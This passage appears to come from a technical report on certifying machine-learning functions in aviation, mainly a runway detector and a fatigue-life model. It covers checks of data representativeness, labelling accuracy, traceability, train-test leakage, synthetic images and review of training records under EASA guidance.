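To check representativeness, the developer compares the distribution of a parameter in the data with its distribution in operation. For parameters in bands or categories, the usual method is the chi-square test. Suppose weather records suggest that, of 1,000 approaches within the ODD, 100 should have a visibility of 5 to 10 km, 300 a visibility of 10 to 20 km, and 600 a better one. The data contain 70, 310 and 620. With O for the observed counts and E for the expected ones, the test statistic is

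χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E = 900/100 + 100/300 + 400/600 = 10

If the data followed the expected shares, the probability of a value of 10 or more (the p-value) would be 0.0067. The developer can conclude that the data contain too few hazy approaches.

The result depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 approaches in the same proportions (7, 31 and 62), χ² is 1 and the p-value is 0.61, so the test misses the shortage. With 100,000 approaches, χ² would be 10 for shares of 9.7%, 30.1% and 60.2%, even though the difference from the expected shares hardly matters. A high p-value is therefore weak evidence of a match, especially in a small data set. The developer should also state how large a difference would be acceptable.

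For continuous parameters such as sun elevation, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test avoids the need for bands. It compares cumulative curves, where F(x) is the share of approaches with a sun elevation of x or less, and takes the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ | F_data(x) − F_operation(x) |

At the usual 5% significance level, the test rejects a match when D is more than about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of independent approaches. If 40% of the data have the sun below 20° but only 30% of operations do, D is at least 0.10. With 1,000 approaches the limit is 0.043, so the data fail, but with 100 approaches the limit is 0.136 and a D of 0.10 would pass. The test is also least sensitive at the ends of the range, where many of the rare conditions are. For a single average, such as mean image brightness, a simpler Z-test is enough.

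All these tests are usually applied to one parameter at a time, so a data set can match operations on every parameter and still lack some combinations of them. Suppose half of operations have a low sun and half have a wet runway, independently of each other. A data set in which half the approaches have a low sun and a wet runway, and the rest have a high sun and a dry runway, matches both proportions. But it has no approaches that combine a low sun with a dry runway or a high sun with a wet one.

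### Checks on the images themselves

EASA acknowledges that comparing parameters may not be enough for images, because nobody can define parameters for every possible background. It therefore lists methods that work on the images directly.

Principal component analysis reduces each image to two or three numbers so that the whole data set can be seen in one plot. A greyscale image of a million pixels is a point in a space with a million dimensions. The method finds the direction in that space along which the images vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and plots each image by its position along these directions. EASA expects the points of a complete data set to fill the plot evenly. A gap suggests missing images, and a dense cluster suggests too many of one kind.

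The directions of greatest variation may not be the ones that matter. In runway images, they would probably reflect overall brightness and the position of the horizon. A faded threshold marking changes only a few hundred pixels, so images with and without one would appear in almost the same place on the plot. An empty region may also correspond to images that cannot exist. An evenly filled plot is a sign that the data are complete, but not that they are representative, because operating conditions do not all occur equally often.

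Entropy measures how varied the contents of an image are. If pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i, the entropy is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

An image in a single shade of grey has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has 8 bits. EASA's idea is that some regions of the data may be so complex that they probably have too few examples, and entropy could help find these regions. For instance, approaches over a town might need more images than approaches over the sea. But this version of the measure ignores where the pixels are, so shuffling all the pixels of a runway image destroys the runway without changing the entropy. EASA therefore warns developers to choose carefully which elements they calculate the entropy from.

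Similarity analysis compares two data sets sample by sample. For each test image, the developer might find the most similar training image and record the distance between the two. Test images with no close neighbour indicate conditions that the training set lacks. The results depend on how distance is measured. If images are compared pixel by pixel, shifting a runway a few pixels to the side can make the same scene look very different, and haze may make two different runways look nearly identical. Even with a good measure, the method cannot detect a condition that is missing from both sets, because it only compares them with each other.

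A further option, the distribution discriminator, comes from a 2020 report by EASA and Daedalean. This function takes a data set and returns the probability that the set comes from the intended distribution. The developer has to show that the probability is high for sets from that distribution and low for other sets. One way to build such a function is to train a classifier to tell the project's images from images taken in operation. If the classifier does no better than guessing, it gives no evidence that the two collections differ, although another classifier might find a difference.

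A discriminator needs no labelled corners, so it can be run on new flights without labelling their images first. It can detect differences that no ODD parameter describes, but also irrelevant ones, such as the noise pattern of a different camera. It is harder to show that the probability is low for the wrong data, because the developer can test only the wrong data that somebody has collected. For example, a discriminator that rejects images of snow and night landings may still accept the solar farm.

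### What MLEAP found

EASA commissioned the research project Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) to try such methods in practice. According to an EASA presentation (2024), the project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros from the EU. The French testing laboratory LNE led the work on data, with Airbus Protect and Numalis as partners. They began with "toy" problems, where mistakes in applying a method are easy to notice, then moved to larger data sets and finally to three aviation uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions (ACAS Xu).

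| Data | Size |
|---|---|
| Photographs of clothing, and handwritten digits | 60,000 training images each |
| Plants | 111,190 images |
| Craters | 1,000 training images |
| Recorded voices | 8,338 recordings of 400 speakers |
| Heartbeats | 50,000 samples |
| Air traffic control speech | about 34 hours of open recordings and 150 hours from Airbus |
| Collision avoidance | points from lookup tables, divided among 45 models |

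Completeness is much easier to define for some aviation uses than for others. The collision-avoidance networks only have to reproduce existing lookup tables, so the tables define both the range of inputs and the correct output for each input. The developers could divide the ODD into parts to match the 45 models and check each part against the tables.

Coverage is harder to check for speech, but a simple count can still reveal gaps. The system had to understand controllers with French and Chinese accents. The 34 hours of open recordings include Czech, Slovak, German, French, Australian and American speakers, but only the Airbus recordings include Chinese accents. The open recordings alone would therefore not have covered the Chinese-accent requirement. Background noise and the speed of speech are harder to count because someone first has to decide how to measure them.

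The MLEAP Consortium's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), is cautiously positive about the methods. They gave useful results for tables of numbers and for images, and the researchers dismissed few of them. They gave no helpful results for speech, which the researchers had converted into lists of numbers called embeddings. No method was enough by itself on any particular problem, and all of them "remain fuzzy" in the information they provide.

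Hardly any of these methods measure completeness or representativeness directly. They measure density, distance or variety, and someone has to interpret the results. The researchers identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, some from the ODD, some from the development process and some from other aspects of data quality. Ideally a method would isolate each factor, but none of the methods tested isolated even a few. An empty region in a plot could mean that the team forgot to fly in winter, that that combination of conditions is impossible, or that an earlier step removed those images as outliers. Only someone who knows both the aircraft and the data can tell which, so the MLEAP Consortium concluded that all the methods require rigorous expert analysis. EASA adopted this conclusion in Issue 02, which calls for a case-by-case assessment using several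 methods.

This conclusion is reasonable, but it poses a problem for certification because two experts may disagree about whether a gap matters, and an authority has no agreed threshold for settling the question. The project recommends that experts use the ODD before training to identify which data to collect, and the model's errors after training to find conditions where the data are too sparse.

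### The checks on a fatigue-life model

*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues, 2025) gives a more complete set of numbers. Its model predicts how many flights a military aircraft could make before a detectable crack formed in its wing. Engineers would use the model on the ground for design and maintenance planning, so it is not a flight function. The data cover 1,064 combinations of 38 places on the wing, seven types of mission and four values for how strongly a hole or notch concentrates the stress. For each place, the researchers used five missions for training, one for validation and one for testing. A random split of the combinations could have left some places out of the test set and put nearly identical cases in both the training and test sets.

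They then checked whether the test data resembled the training data. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test showed no significant difference for the five stress variables or the fatigue life, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.95. The Anderson-Darling test, which puts more weight on the ends of a distribution, gave a p-value of 0.25 for all six, perhaps because some common software reports no higher value. For variables with only a few possible values, they used the chi-square test. It showed no significant difference in stress concentration (p = 1.00) or time on the ground (p = 0.92), but it did show one in the number of flights and the time in the air (both p = 0.001).

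Ladrón and colleagues still accept the split because the two failing variables cover similar ranges in both sets. They may be right, but they replaced a comparison of distributions with a weaker comparison of ranges after seeing the result, which is close to what EASA warns about. The p-values are also hard to interpret because the samples are not independent. The number of flights is a property of the mission, so the same few values recur across the 38 places.

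The other check, from *Towards certification* (2024), divides the data into boxes called voxels and measures the distance from each test point to the nearest training point in its box. A test point is valid if this distance lies between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the distances usual in that box. A point that is too close nearly copies a training example, which makes the test too easy. A point that is too far away is isolated, in a region where the model had few training examples to learn from. Among the 121 test points, Ladrón and colleagues found three that were too close, with a mean error of 0.76%, and eight that were isolated, with a mean error of 10.21%.

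The difference is in the expected direction, though it is based on 11 points. The isolated points are not clearly worse than the rest, because the mean error in predicted life over the whole test set was 11.37%, or 3.99% for the lives of under a million flights that matter most for safety. The remaining 110 points make up 90.9% of the test set, less than the 95% that *Towards certification* requires. That threshold seems too strict for a set of this size. About 5% of points, or six, should fall outside the percentiles by chance, so even a perfectly good split would miss the threshold around half the time. However, this split has 11 points outside, nearly twice as many as expected by chance.

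The most useful finding came from the model's errors. Its predictions of in-flight stress were somewhat worse for one mission, A. In steady flight, mission A's mean error was 1.12%, compared with 0.60% to 0.79% for the other missions. The researchers plotted mission A's altitudes and weights and found that some lay in a poorly sampled part of the data. The MLEAP project recommends using this kind of feedback from a trained model.

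These checks compare the training data with the test data, and both come from the same seven types of mission. The checks do not involve the missions that the aircraft will fly in future, so if an air force starts flying an eighth type at low altitude with heavy loads, the p-values and distances will not change.

### Where the operating distribution comes from

The same circularity arises with the runway detector. To judge whether the images represent operating conditions, the developer needs to know how those conditions are distributed, but often the only evidence of that is the images themselves. EASA describes obtaining reliable information about this distribution as one of the major difficulties in assessing completeness.

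Suppose a team collects all its images between April and September and randomly divides the approaches into training and test sets. Because both sets come from the same pool, the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests will usually show that they match, the similarity analysis will show close neighbours, and a discriminator will fail to tell them apart. The team still has no evidence of how the function performs in winter, and the test score will be too high if low sun and bare trees make runways harder to find.

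For some parameters, the developer can get the distribution from other sources. Flight schedules give the airfields and times of landings, astronomy gives the position of the sun at those times, airport weather reports give the visibility, and runway databases give the widths and surfaces. These records can be matched by time and place, so they also show how often conditions occur together. A developer who compared the data with them would immediately notice the missing winter. Similarly, the fatigue engineers used the flight records of a comparable aircraft to help derive the gust and manoeuvre loads.

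No such records exist for scenery or worn markings, so the developer needs new images from flights chosen at random rather than by the team that collected the original data. These images can also give a rough idea of what is still missing. If people sort the approaches by type of surroundings, the chance that the next approach belongs to an unseen type is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of approaches (the Good-Turing estimate). For example, if 30 types appear only once in 2,000 random approaches, about 1.5% of future approaches will belong to an unseen type. The figure depends on how finely people divide the types, so it can guide how much more data to collect but does not measure safety.

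Even a perfect sample describes only present operations, and the function itself may change them. A crew with a runway detector on board might accept approaches in haze that they would have avoided without it, and an operator might open a route to airfields unlike any in the data. No one can tell from data collected beforehand how much the distribution of operating conditions will change.

The developer can rely less on an exact estimate of the distribution by working out which values would be acceptable. In the fog example, if s is the share of landings in fog, the error in operation is 0.1% + 4.9% · s. With a limit of 0.2%, the detector is acceptable if no more than about 2% of landings are in fog. The developer then needs evidence only that the share stays below 2%, which years of weather reports might well provide. The operator can check the share for each new airfield.

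A stricter approach is to require the detector to meet the limit in every condition separately. If the error rate is below 0.2% in each cell of the ODD, it is below 0.2% for any mixture of cells, so the developer does not need to know how common each cell is. Completeness then largely replaces representativeness, although the images within each cell still have to resemble those in operation. This approach requires many more test landings in rare conditions, and a detector with a 5% error rate in fog would fail unless its ODD excluded fog.

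## Checking labels, data sources and the separation of data sets

Images that cover the whole ODD are still poor evidence if their labels are wrong or the test images nearly duplicate the training images. The developer therefore has to check the labels, know where each image came from, and keep the test set separate from the other data sets.

### Annotation rules and double labelling

Under Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, the developer should write, refine and review annotation requirements that apply to every data point. Objective DM-02-SL adds that the finished labels must meet the data quality requirements. People or software can do the labelling, and so can an outside supplier if the developer sets the quality the supplier must achieve.

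The labelling rules for the runway detector have to settle cases on which careful people would disagree, such as what to do when a tree hides a corner of the runway. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), an open data set for runway detection, includes only fully visible runways, which avoids this problem.

Airports with several runways need a further labelling rule, because an image may show runways that the aircraft is not approaching. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) compared two such rules in *LARD 2.0*, the enlarged version of the data set. The strict rule labels only runways for which the aircraft is inside the permitted approach cone, and the wider rule also labels those for which it is slightly outside. They trained one detector under each rule and scored both by average precision, which has a maximum of 1 and rises as a detector finds more of the labelled runways,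 fits its boxes to them more closely and reports fewer boxes where no runway is labelled.

| Detector | Score under the strict rule | Score under the wider rule |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the strict rule | 0.697 | 0.650 |
| Trained on the wider rule | 0.627 | 0.694 |

Each detector's outputs were the same in both columns, but which detector looked better depended on the labelling rule. The developer therefore has to derive the rule from the aircraft's requirements and settle it before testing.

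Double labelling checks how consistently people apply the rules. If two annotators make independent errors with the same standard deviation σ, the differences between their marks have a standard deviation of √2 · σ. A standard deviation of 0.7 pixels in the differences therefore suggests one of about 0.5 pixels in each annotator's errors, and averaging the two marks reduces this to about 0.35. This comparison can't reveal mistakes that both annotators make, such as marking the start of the pavement instead of the landing threshold. Finding those requires comparing a sample of the labels with an independent source, such as an airport survey.

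### Labels calculated from positions

Marking images by hand is slow. The first LARD paper included only 103 hand-labelled images from real landings for this reason, although Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, give a figure of 1,800 for the data set. The alternative is to calculate the labels. If the developer knows where the runway corners are on the ground, where the camera was and which way it pointed, software can work out where the corners appear in the image. It subtracts the camera's position from the corner's position and rotates the result to line up with the camera. This gives the corner's distance to the side (X), up or down (Y) and straight ahead (Z). The corner's offsets from the centre of the image, in pixels, are then

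u = f · X / Z and v = f · Y / Z

where f depends on the camera. For an image 1,000 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, f is about 866.

Every input to this calculation can be wrong. The table shows how far some illustrative errors would move a label for the runway detector:

| Error | Shift at 3,000 m | Shift at 300 m |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft or runway corner 1 m off to the side | 0.3 pixels | 2.9 pixels |
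| Camera direction off by 0.1° | 1.5 pixels | 1.5 pixels |
| Image time off by 0.05 s while the nose swings at 3° per second | 2.3 pixels | 2.3 pixels |
| Image time off by 0.05 s in steady flight at 40 m/s, runway 30 m wide | under 0.01 pixels | 0.3 pixels |

An earlier section gave the example requirement that labels lie within half a pixel of the true position. At 300 m, half a pixel is a lateral distance of 17 cm, so the survey and the measured aircraft position both have to be more accurate than that. The camera's direction has to be known to within about 0.03°. Timing errors matter mainly when the aircraft is turning or in turbulence, so a developer could discard frames with high rotation rates, but the data would then contain too few rough approaches.

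Chigot and colleagues calculated the labels for their real images from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runways. They name miscalibration and cloud as causes of wrong labels but do not give an error rate. Cloud causes wrong labels because the calculation gives a runway's position even when cloud hides the runway from the camera.

Bougacha and colleagues do give a size for one of these errors. They started from an open database of runway corners around the world and found its positions usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where an airport had repainted its markings or the satellite imagery was misaligned. An error of 3 m to the side moves a label by 0.9 pixels at 3,000 m and 8.7 pixels at 300 m. Correcting the database once would not have been enough, because the same coordinates fall in slightly different places in different virtual globes and flight simulators. The researchers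 therefore built a separate database for each image source:

1. They placed a virtual camera above each runway threshold, looking straight down.
2. They reviewed the pictures and discarded those with missing runways or markings.
3. They trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled pictures to find the striped threshold markings, whose lower corners are also the corners of the runway.
4. They converted the pixel positions of those corners back into latitude and longitude.

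The last step depends on the camera's height above the ground. If the height is wrong by 1%, the corners of a runway 45 m wide come out about 0.2 m too far in or out, which exceeds the 17 cm given above. The third step makes the labels depend on another learned model, and any error in that model's output for a runway carries over to every image of that runway from that source. A developer who used this method for certification would need to compare a sample of the results with surveyed corners.

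### How label error limits a test result

Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, write a label as f(x) + δ, the true answer plus a small error from measurement or annotation. A test can measure only the difference between the model's output and this imperfect label. If the label errors average zero and are unrelated to the model's errors, the typical (root-mean-square) sizes combine as

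measured error² = model error² + label error²

With a model error of 1 pixel and a label error of 0.5 pixels, the measured error is 1.12 pixels, which is close enough to the model error. With a label error of 2 pixels, the measured error is 2.24 pixels. Halving the model error to 0.5 pixels would then reduce the measured error only to 2.06 pixels, and the team might conclude that its work had achieved little.

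Errors that the training and test labels share, such as a threshold marked in the wrong place, are more dangerous because the detector learns them and still passes its tests. If the camera on the test aircraft points 0.1° away from the recorded direction, every calculated label moves by 1.5 pixels in the same direction. On another aircraft with a correctly aligned camera, the detector's corners will then be 1.5 pixels out. At a distance of 3,000 m, that is about 5 m to the side, or 100 m along the ground if the shift is up or down. EASA's list of data errors includes bias from using different cameras in development and operation, and errors from relying on a single source.

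For a yes-or-no output, such as whether a runway is in view, it is possible to set limits without assuming that the errors are unrelated. If the model disagrees with the labels in a share m of the images, and a share r of the labels are wrong, then

|m − r| ≤ true error rate ≤ m + r

Suppose the model disagrees with 1.1% of the labels and 1% of the labels are wrong. Its true error rate could be anywhere from 0.1%, if nearly all the disagreements are labelling mistakes, to 2.1%, if the model has reproduced every labelling mistake. If the model disagrees with only 0.2% of the labels, its true error rate is at least 0.8%, because it must have reproduced most of the mistakes. A model that appears more accurate than its labels should therefore prompt an investigation.

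To show a true error rate below 0.2%, the developer needs m + r to be below 0.2%, for example with each below 0.1%. Checking the label error rate takes a careful review of a random sample of labels. If 0.1% of labels were wrong, a sample of 3,000 independent labels would have only about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes, so finding none is reasonable evidence that the rate is lower. Reviewing only the images where the model and the labels disagree would miss the labelling mistakes that the model has learned.

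### Tracing each image to its source

EASA wants the developer to be able to trace the data sets unambiguously back to the source data, through every intermediate version, and to show that each processing operation is reproducible. For a runway image, the record might include the flight, the camera and its calibration, the time, the version of the runway survey, the annotators, each processing step with its software version, and the data set that contains the image.

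Such records help the developer trace and correct errors. If an airport moved a threshold in May, the developer can find all later images of that runway with labels from the old survey, correct the labels and identify the models trained on those images. Without the records, the developer would have to inspect the whole collection or leave the errors in.

In LARD 2.0, a scenario file records the image size and field of view, the aircraft's position and attitude, the airport, the runway, the date and time, and the runway database. Software can recreate both the generated image and its label from this file. The file alone may not be enough for certification, because virtual globe providers update their imagery and the same file could produce a different image two years later. The developer should also keep the original images, with checksums.

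Processing steps can make correct labels wrong. Cropping 100 pixels from the left of an image moves every corner 100 pixels, so the software has to change the labelled coordinates to match. Mirroring an image, which EASA mentions as a way to add data, also turns the left-hand corners into right-hand ones. If the software moves the points but keeps their order, the detector receives contradictory examples. EASA therefore calls for a mechanism that keeps the data within the quality requirements after every transformation.

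Developers also need to record which images they delete and why. The plan for LARD 2.0 was to include 30 images of each of about 980 runways from each of five sources, or roughly 147,000 images, but about 110,000 remained after quality control. The researchers discarded images with missing or badly degraded markings and images whose calculated camera position was inside a hillside. These are good reasons, but the losses are probably greatest at airports surrounded by high ground, and a reviewer can't judge whether that matters without a record of the deletions. EASA includes mistakes in removing supposed outliers among the errors to look for.

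Configuration control means that each released version of a data set has an identifier and stays unchanged, so any correction creates a new version. Each trained model's record includes the identifier of the version used to train it. EASA's conference paper of September 2026 lists configuration control and controls on labelling as parts of AI assurance. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as requiring traceability, independence between data sets, quality controls and, where necessary, labelling. Issue 02 covers the same subjects. A white paper from the research project JARVIS (2026) also includes long-term maintenance in a data set's life cycle.

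### What independence means for video

EASA says the test set for safety-related applications should have "no common data point" with the training and validation sets. This condition is too weak for video if read literally, because neighbouring frames count as different data points even when they are nearly identical. If an aircraft approaches a runway at 40 m/s and its camera records ten frames per second, a runway 30 m wide seen from 3,000 m appears 8.66 pixels wide in one frame and 8.67 in the next.

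If a developer assigns 80% of frames to the training set at random, both neighbours of a test frame avoid the training set only 4% of the time (0.2²), so 96% of test frames have a neighbour there. The developer can prevent this by keeping larger units together:

| Unit kept together | What training and test images can still share | What the test score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | the same approach, a tenth of a second apart | performance on frames between those in the training set |
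| Flight | the runway, its markings and its surroundings | performance on new flights to the same runways |
| Airport | the camera, the region and the season | performance at new airports |

How to split the data depends on the ODD. If the ODD lists 40 named runways, a split by flight is suitable, preferably with test flights on later dates. If the detector has to work at any suitable runway, only a split by airport tests that. Splitting by runway is not quite enough, because parallel runways share their surroundings and the two directions of one runway share a strip of asphalt. For this reason, Bougacha and colleagues put about half of their airports in the training set and half in the test set.

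A larger unit also shows more clearly how much evidence there is, since a thousand images of one runway provide little evidence about other runways. The first LARD training set had 14,433 images of only 32 runways, about 451 of each. Ducoffe and colleagues chose that number per runway as a compromise. Thousands of images per runway would have been too similar, while a few dozen would have meant marking the corners of many more runways by hand.

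### How much leakage changes the score

Leakage occurs when information about the test images reaches the model through training. The MLEAP Consortium lists poor data splits among the common mistakes in developing learned systems. Several studies outside aviation have measured the effect of leakage.

The closest match to the choice above is in *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026), which tests networks that separate the surface colours in a scene from its lighting. The score, in decibels (higher is better), was 17.65 with a random split of frames, 17.28 when the test frames came from a later part of the same scenes, and 16.16 when whole scenes were kept for testing. The drop from 17.65 to 16.16 corresponds to about 41% more squared error. Splitting by time removed only a quarter of the inflation in the random-split score, because the characters, materials and lighting stayed the same throughout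 a scene. A team that trained on the first half of each approach and tested on the second half would have much the same problem.

*Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) compares validation scores with results on a separate test set. With a random split, a detector for photographs of wheat scored 80.0 in validation but 61.5 on the test set. When the researchers kept related images together, the validation score fell to 70.0, while the test score was 62.5. The detector performed about as well as before, but the validation score was a more accurate estimate of its performance. The remaining gap of 7.5 points presumably comes from other differences between the two sets of images. On drone photographs, a random split gave 38.0 in validation and 29.1 on the test set.

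These figures do not predict the size of the effect for runways. It could be larger, because an approach video changes very slowly and one airport may supply hundreds of images.

Records of flights and airports are the best basis for separating the sets, but software can look for duplicates that the records miss. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of photographs of data-centre hardware, gives each image a 64-bit code that changes little when the image changes little. It puts images in the same group if their codes differ from that of a central image in at most six bits. Altered copies normally join the group of their original. The leakage rate is then

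L = test images with a group member in the training set / all test images

A random split gave a rate of 75%. Keeping groups together reduced it to zero, but only for duplicates that the code can detect.

Such codes would be less reliable for runways. From far away, the runway covers only a few pixels, so the code depends mostly on the sky and the ground, and hazy images of different airports could look like duplicates. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) describes a similar problem with wildlife cameras, where dark and overexposed frames linked unrelated pictures. The researchers accepted a match between codes only if a neural network also rated the two images as similar.

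Another check, from *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024), is to add leakage on purpose. The researchers copied test images into the training set in steps and retrained the detector. On a clean split of one driving data set, 10 to 20% leakage raised the scores sharply. On splits that already leaked, the scores never rose by more than 5%. A small rise is therefore a warning sign that the split already leaks, although the rise would also be small for a detector that already had a near-perfect score.

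Information can also leak through developers' decisions. If a team tests several models on the same test set and keeps the best, it has used the test data to choose the model. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must control such repeated evaluations carefully.

### Synthetic images

Flight simulators and virtual globes can cheaply produce images of rare or dangerous conditions. The position of everything in the scene is also known, so the labels can be very accurate once the runway coordinates are right. EASA accepts synthetic data to fill gaps in a data set. For the test set, it prefers real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate, such as for conditions at or beyond the limits of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which approximate a slower and more detailed model, because the detailed model's output is the correct answer in that case.

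A runway detector has to work on real images, so the developer needs to know how much synthetic images differ from them. Visual similarity is weak evidence, because a detector may depend on textures or edges that people do not notice. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024), which uses LARD as its example, notes a "great similarity in the runway's environment" between a real image and generated ones, but a detector could still respond to them differently.

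Bougacha and colleagues measured the differences between five synthetic sources by training detectors on one source and testing them on each of the others. The detector trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane test images but poorly on all the rest. Detectors trained on two virtual globes that drape flat satellite pictures over the ground worked reasonably well on each other's images, and less well on three-dimensional scenes. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. A developer who had trained and tested only in X-Plane would have seen a good score and missed the problem, which strongly supports EASA's preference.

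Chigot and colleagues tested on real images. They had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, and used X-Plane to generate 10,000 synthetic ones from 199 airports. A second synthetic set of the same size was half day and half night. The test images were 200 real ones by day and 200 by night, from eight airports that appeared in none of the training sets, real or synthetic. The scores are average precision out of 100:

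| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Synthetic, day only | 59.0 | not given |
| Real and synthetic, day only | 65.3 | not given |
| Synthetic, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Real (day) and synthetic (day and night) | 66.8 | 43.4 |

By day, detectors trained only on synthetic images did about as well as those trained only on real ones, but the synthetic set had ten times as many images, from ten times as many airports. The detectors had also already been trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both synthetic and real images worked clearly better than training on either alone. At night, synthetic examples nearly tripled the score, but it was still more than 20 points below the daytime score. No detector was trained on real night images, so the results do not show how much of that difference comes from the simulator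 and how much from night being harder.

Label error may also have lowered all these scores, because the labels for the real images came from GPS positions. A distant runway might fill a box 20 pixels wide and 6 high. If the label is one pixel too high, a perfect detector's box shares 100 of the 140 pixels the two boxes cover together, or 71%. The score averages results at ten overlap thresholds from 50% to 95%, and this correct detection would pass only five.

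Mixing real and synthetic data can also cause leakage. A synthetic training image of an airport can reveal the layout shown in a real test image of the same airport, so both kinds of image have to follow the same split, as they did in this study. One of LARD's tasks deliberately tests on real footage of runways that appear as synthetic images in training. This measures the effect of changing the type of image, but not performance at a new airport. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses only LARD's 2,212 synthetic test images, because its model was trained only on synthetic ones. This is reasonable for comparing monitoring methods, but the results cannot show how well the model would detect real runways.

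For certification, the developer can use real images from unseen airports for the main result and synthetic ones for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to fly. To judge how far to trust the synthetic results, it can recreate some real test flights in the simulator, with the same positions, times and weather, and compare the detector's errors image by image. LARD 2.0's generator accepts recorded flight paths, which makes this fairly easy. If the detector misses the runway in 2% of the real images but only 0.5% of the matching synthetic ones, the developer cannot assume that its miss rate in synthetic snow would be the same in real snow.

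## Checking the training process

Even with correct labels and properly separated data sets, training can produce a poor model, because the result also depends on the loss function, the settings and chance. A reviewer can read the training records and ask the developer to retrain the model with small changes and compare the results.

### The training records

In Issue 02, EASA expects the developer to make most of the choices, and to set acceptable levels for the results, before training starts. Objectives LM-01 to LM-08 give a reviewer these items to examine:

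| Item | What the reviewer looks at | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (LM-01) | type of network, input size, sub-models | a distant runway too small for the network to resolve |
| Loss function (LM-02) | its link to the performance requirements | training that improves something the aircraft does not need |
| Settings (LM-02) | step size, number of passes through the data, and how the team chose them | settings tuned on the test set |
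| Starting values (LM-02) | random seed, or the source of weights from earlier training | earlier training on images of the test airports |
| Training software and hardware (LM-03) | versions, known faults, how much the developer relies on them | a result that nobody can reproduce |
| Training curves (LM-05) | loss and error as training proceeds | overfitting, or training that stopped too early |
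| Model selection (LM-05, LM-07) | number of versions tried, with their validation scores | a winner that was only lucky |
| Changes after training (LM-06) | removed or rounded weights | an unmeasured loss of accuracy |

LM-04 concerns limits on the error on new data, which depend mainly on the test set.

A network's architecture can rule out good performance before training begins. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to find runway corners in the LARD 2.0 images of Bougacha and colleagues. The network takes images of 224 × 224 pixels. Shrinking a 1,000-pixel-wide camera image to that size would reduce a 30 m wide runway, seen from 3,000 m away, from 8.7 pixels across to 1.9. The researchers therefore assume that an earlier stage finds the runway and crops the image around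 it. A reviewer would ask how the developer verifies that stage, because the network cannot find corners that the crop has cut off.

The loss function needs the closest review, because training improves whatever the loss measures. The MLEAP Consortium lists unsuitable training objectives, model complexity and evaluation metrics among the common mistakes. In the earlier example, a one-pixel vertical error misplaces a corner by 66 m along the ground and a one-pixel horizontal error misplaces it by only 3.5 m, but a plain squared-distance loss counts both errors equally.

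Valentin and colleagues used a loss that grows with the square of the error up to 8 pixels and linearly beyond that. An error of 40 pixels then counts 144 times as much as one of 2 pixels, instead of 400 times. They found this necessary because the data include hidden runways and other difficult cases, which would otherwise dominate the training. But training then does less to reduce the largest errors, which may be the dangerous ones. Their better network has a median error of 1.9 pixels on the test set but a mean of 4.4, so a reviewer should look at the images with the largest errors as well as typical ones.

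Training curves show the error on the training and validation sets after each pass through the data. If the training error keeps falling while the validation error rises, the model is fitting details specific to the training examples. If both errors stay high, the model may be too simple or the training too short. Two curves that fall together are reassuring only if the sets are properly separate, since near-duplicate frames in both sets would also make both errors fall.

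The reviewer needs to know how many versions of the model the team tried before choosing one. Suppose 200 versions of the runway detector all have a true miss rate of 2%, and the validation set has 2,000 independent images. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best version will show a miss rate of about 1.2% by luck alone. Its miss rate on the test set should be closer to 2%. But EASA warns that if the test exposes a weakness and the team then changes the data or settings, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one.

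### Bias and variance

In the textbook sense, bias and variance describe what happens when a team runs the same training process on many different samples of data. Let y be the true answer for an image x, f_D(x) the output of the model trained on sample D, and f̄(x) the average output over all the samples. Leaving aside label errors,

average of (f_D(x) − y)² = (f̄(x) − y)² + average of (f_D(x) − f̄(x))²

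The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Suppose a runway corner is at pixel 500, and five detectors trained on different samples put it at 502, 505, 503, 506 and 504. Their average is 504, so the bias is 4 pixels and its square is 16. The variance around 504 is 2, and the mean squared error is 18. Training on more data of the same kind would reduce the variance, but the detectors would still put the corner about 4 pixels too far to one side.

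A developer rarely has many separate data sets, so LM-07 suggests reusing one. In bootstrapping, the developer draws a new training set at random from the existing one, putting each item back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. The developer repeats this, trains a model on each new set, and compares the models on the validation images. For the runway detector, the items should be whole airports or at least whole runways, because drawing near-duplicate frames individually would make the variance look much too small. With 32 runways, as in the first LARD training set, each sample would contain about 20 different ones.

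Another option is k-fold sampling, which divides the data into k parts and trains k models, each with a different part left out. With ten parts, any two training sets share 89% of their data, so the models differ less than models trained on independent data would.

EASA calculates bias and variance differently for LM-08, the objective that compares them with the developer's acceptance levels. It takes the one selected model and defines bias as the mean of its errors on the training set, and variance as the statistical variance of those errors. This variance measures how much the errors differ from image to image, not how much the model would change if it were trained on different data. A detector that had memorised every training image would have zero bias and zero variance, and would therefore pass LM-08.

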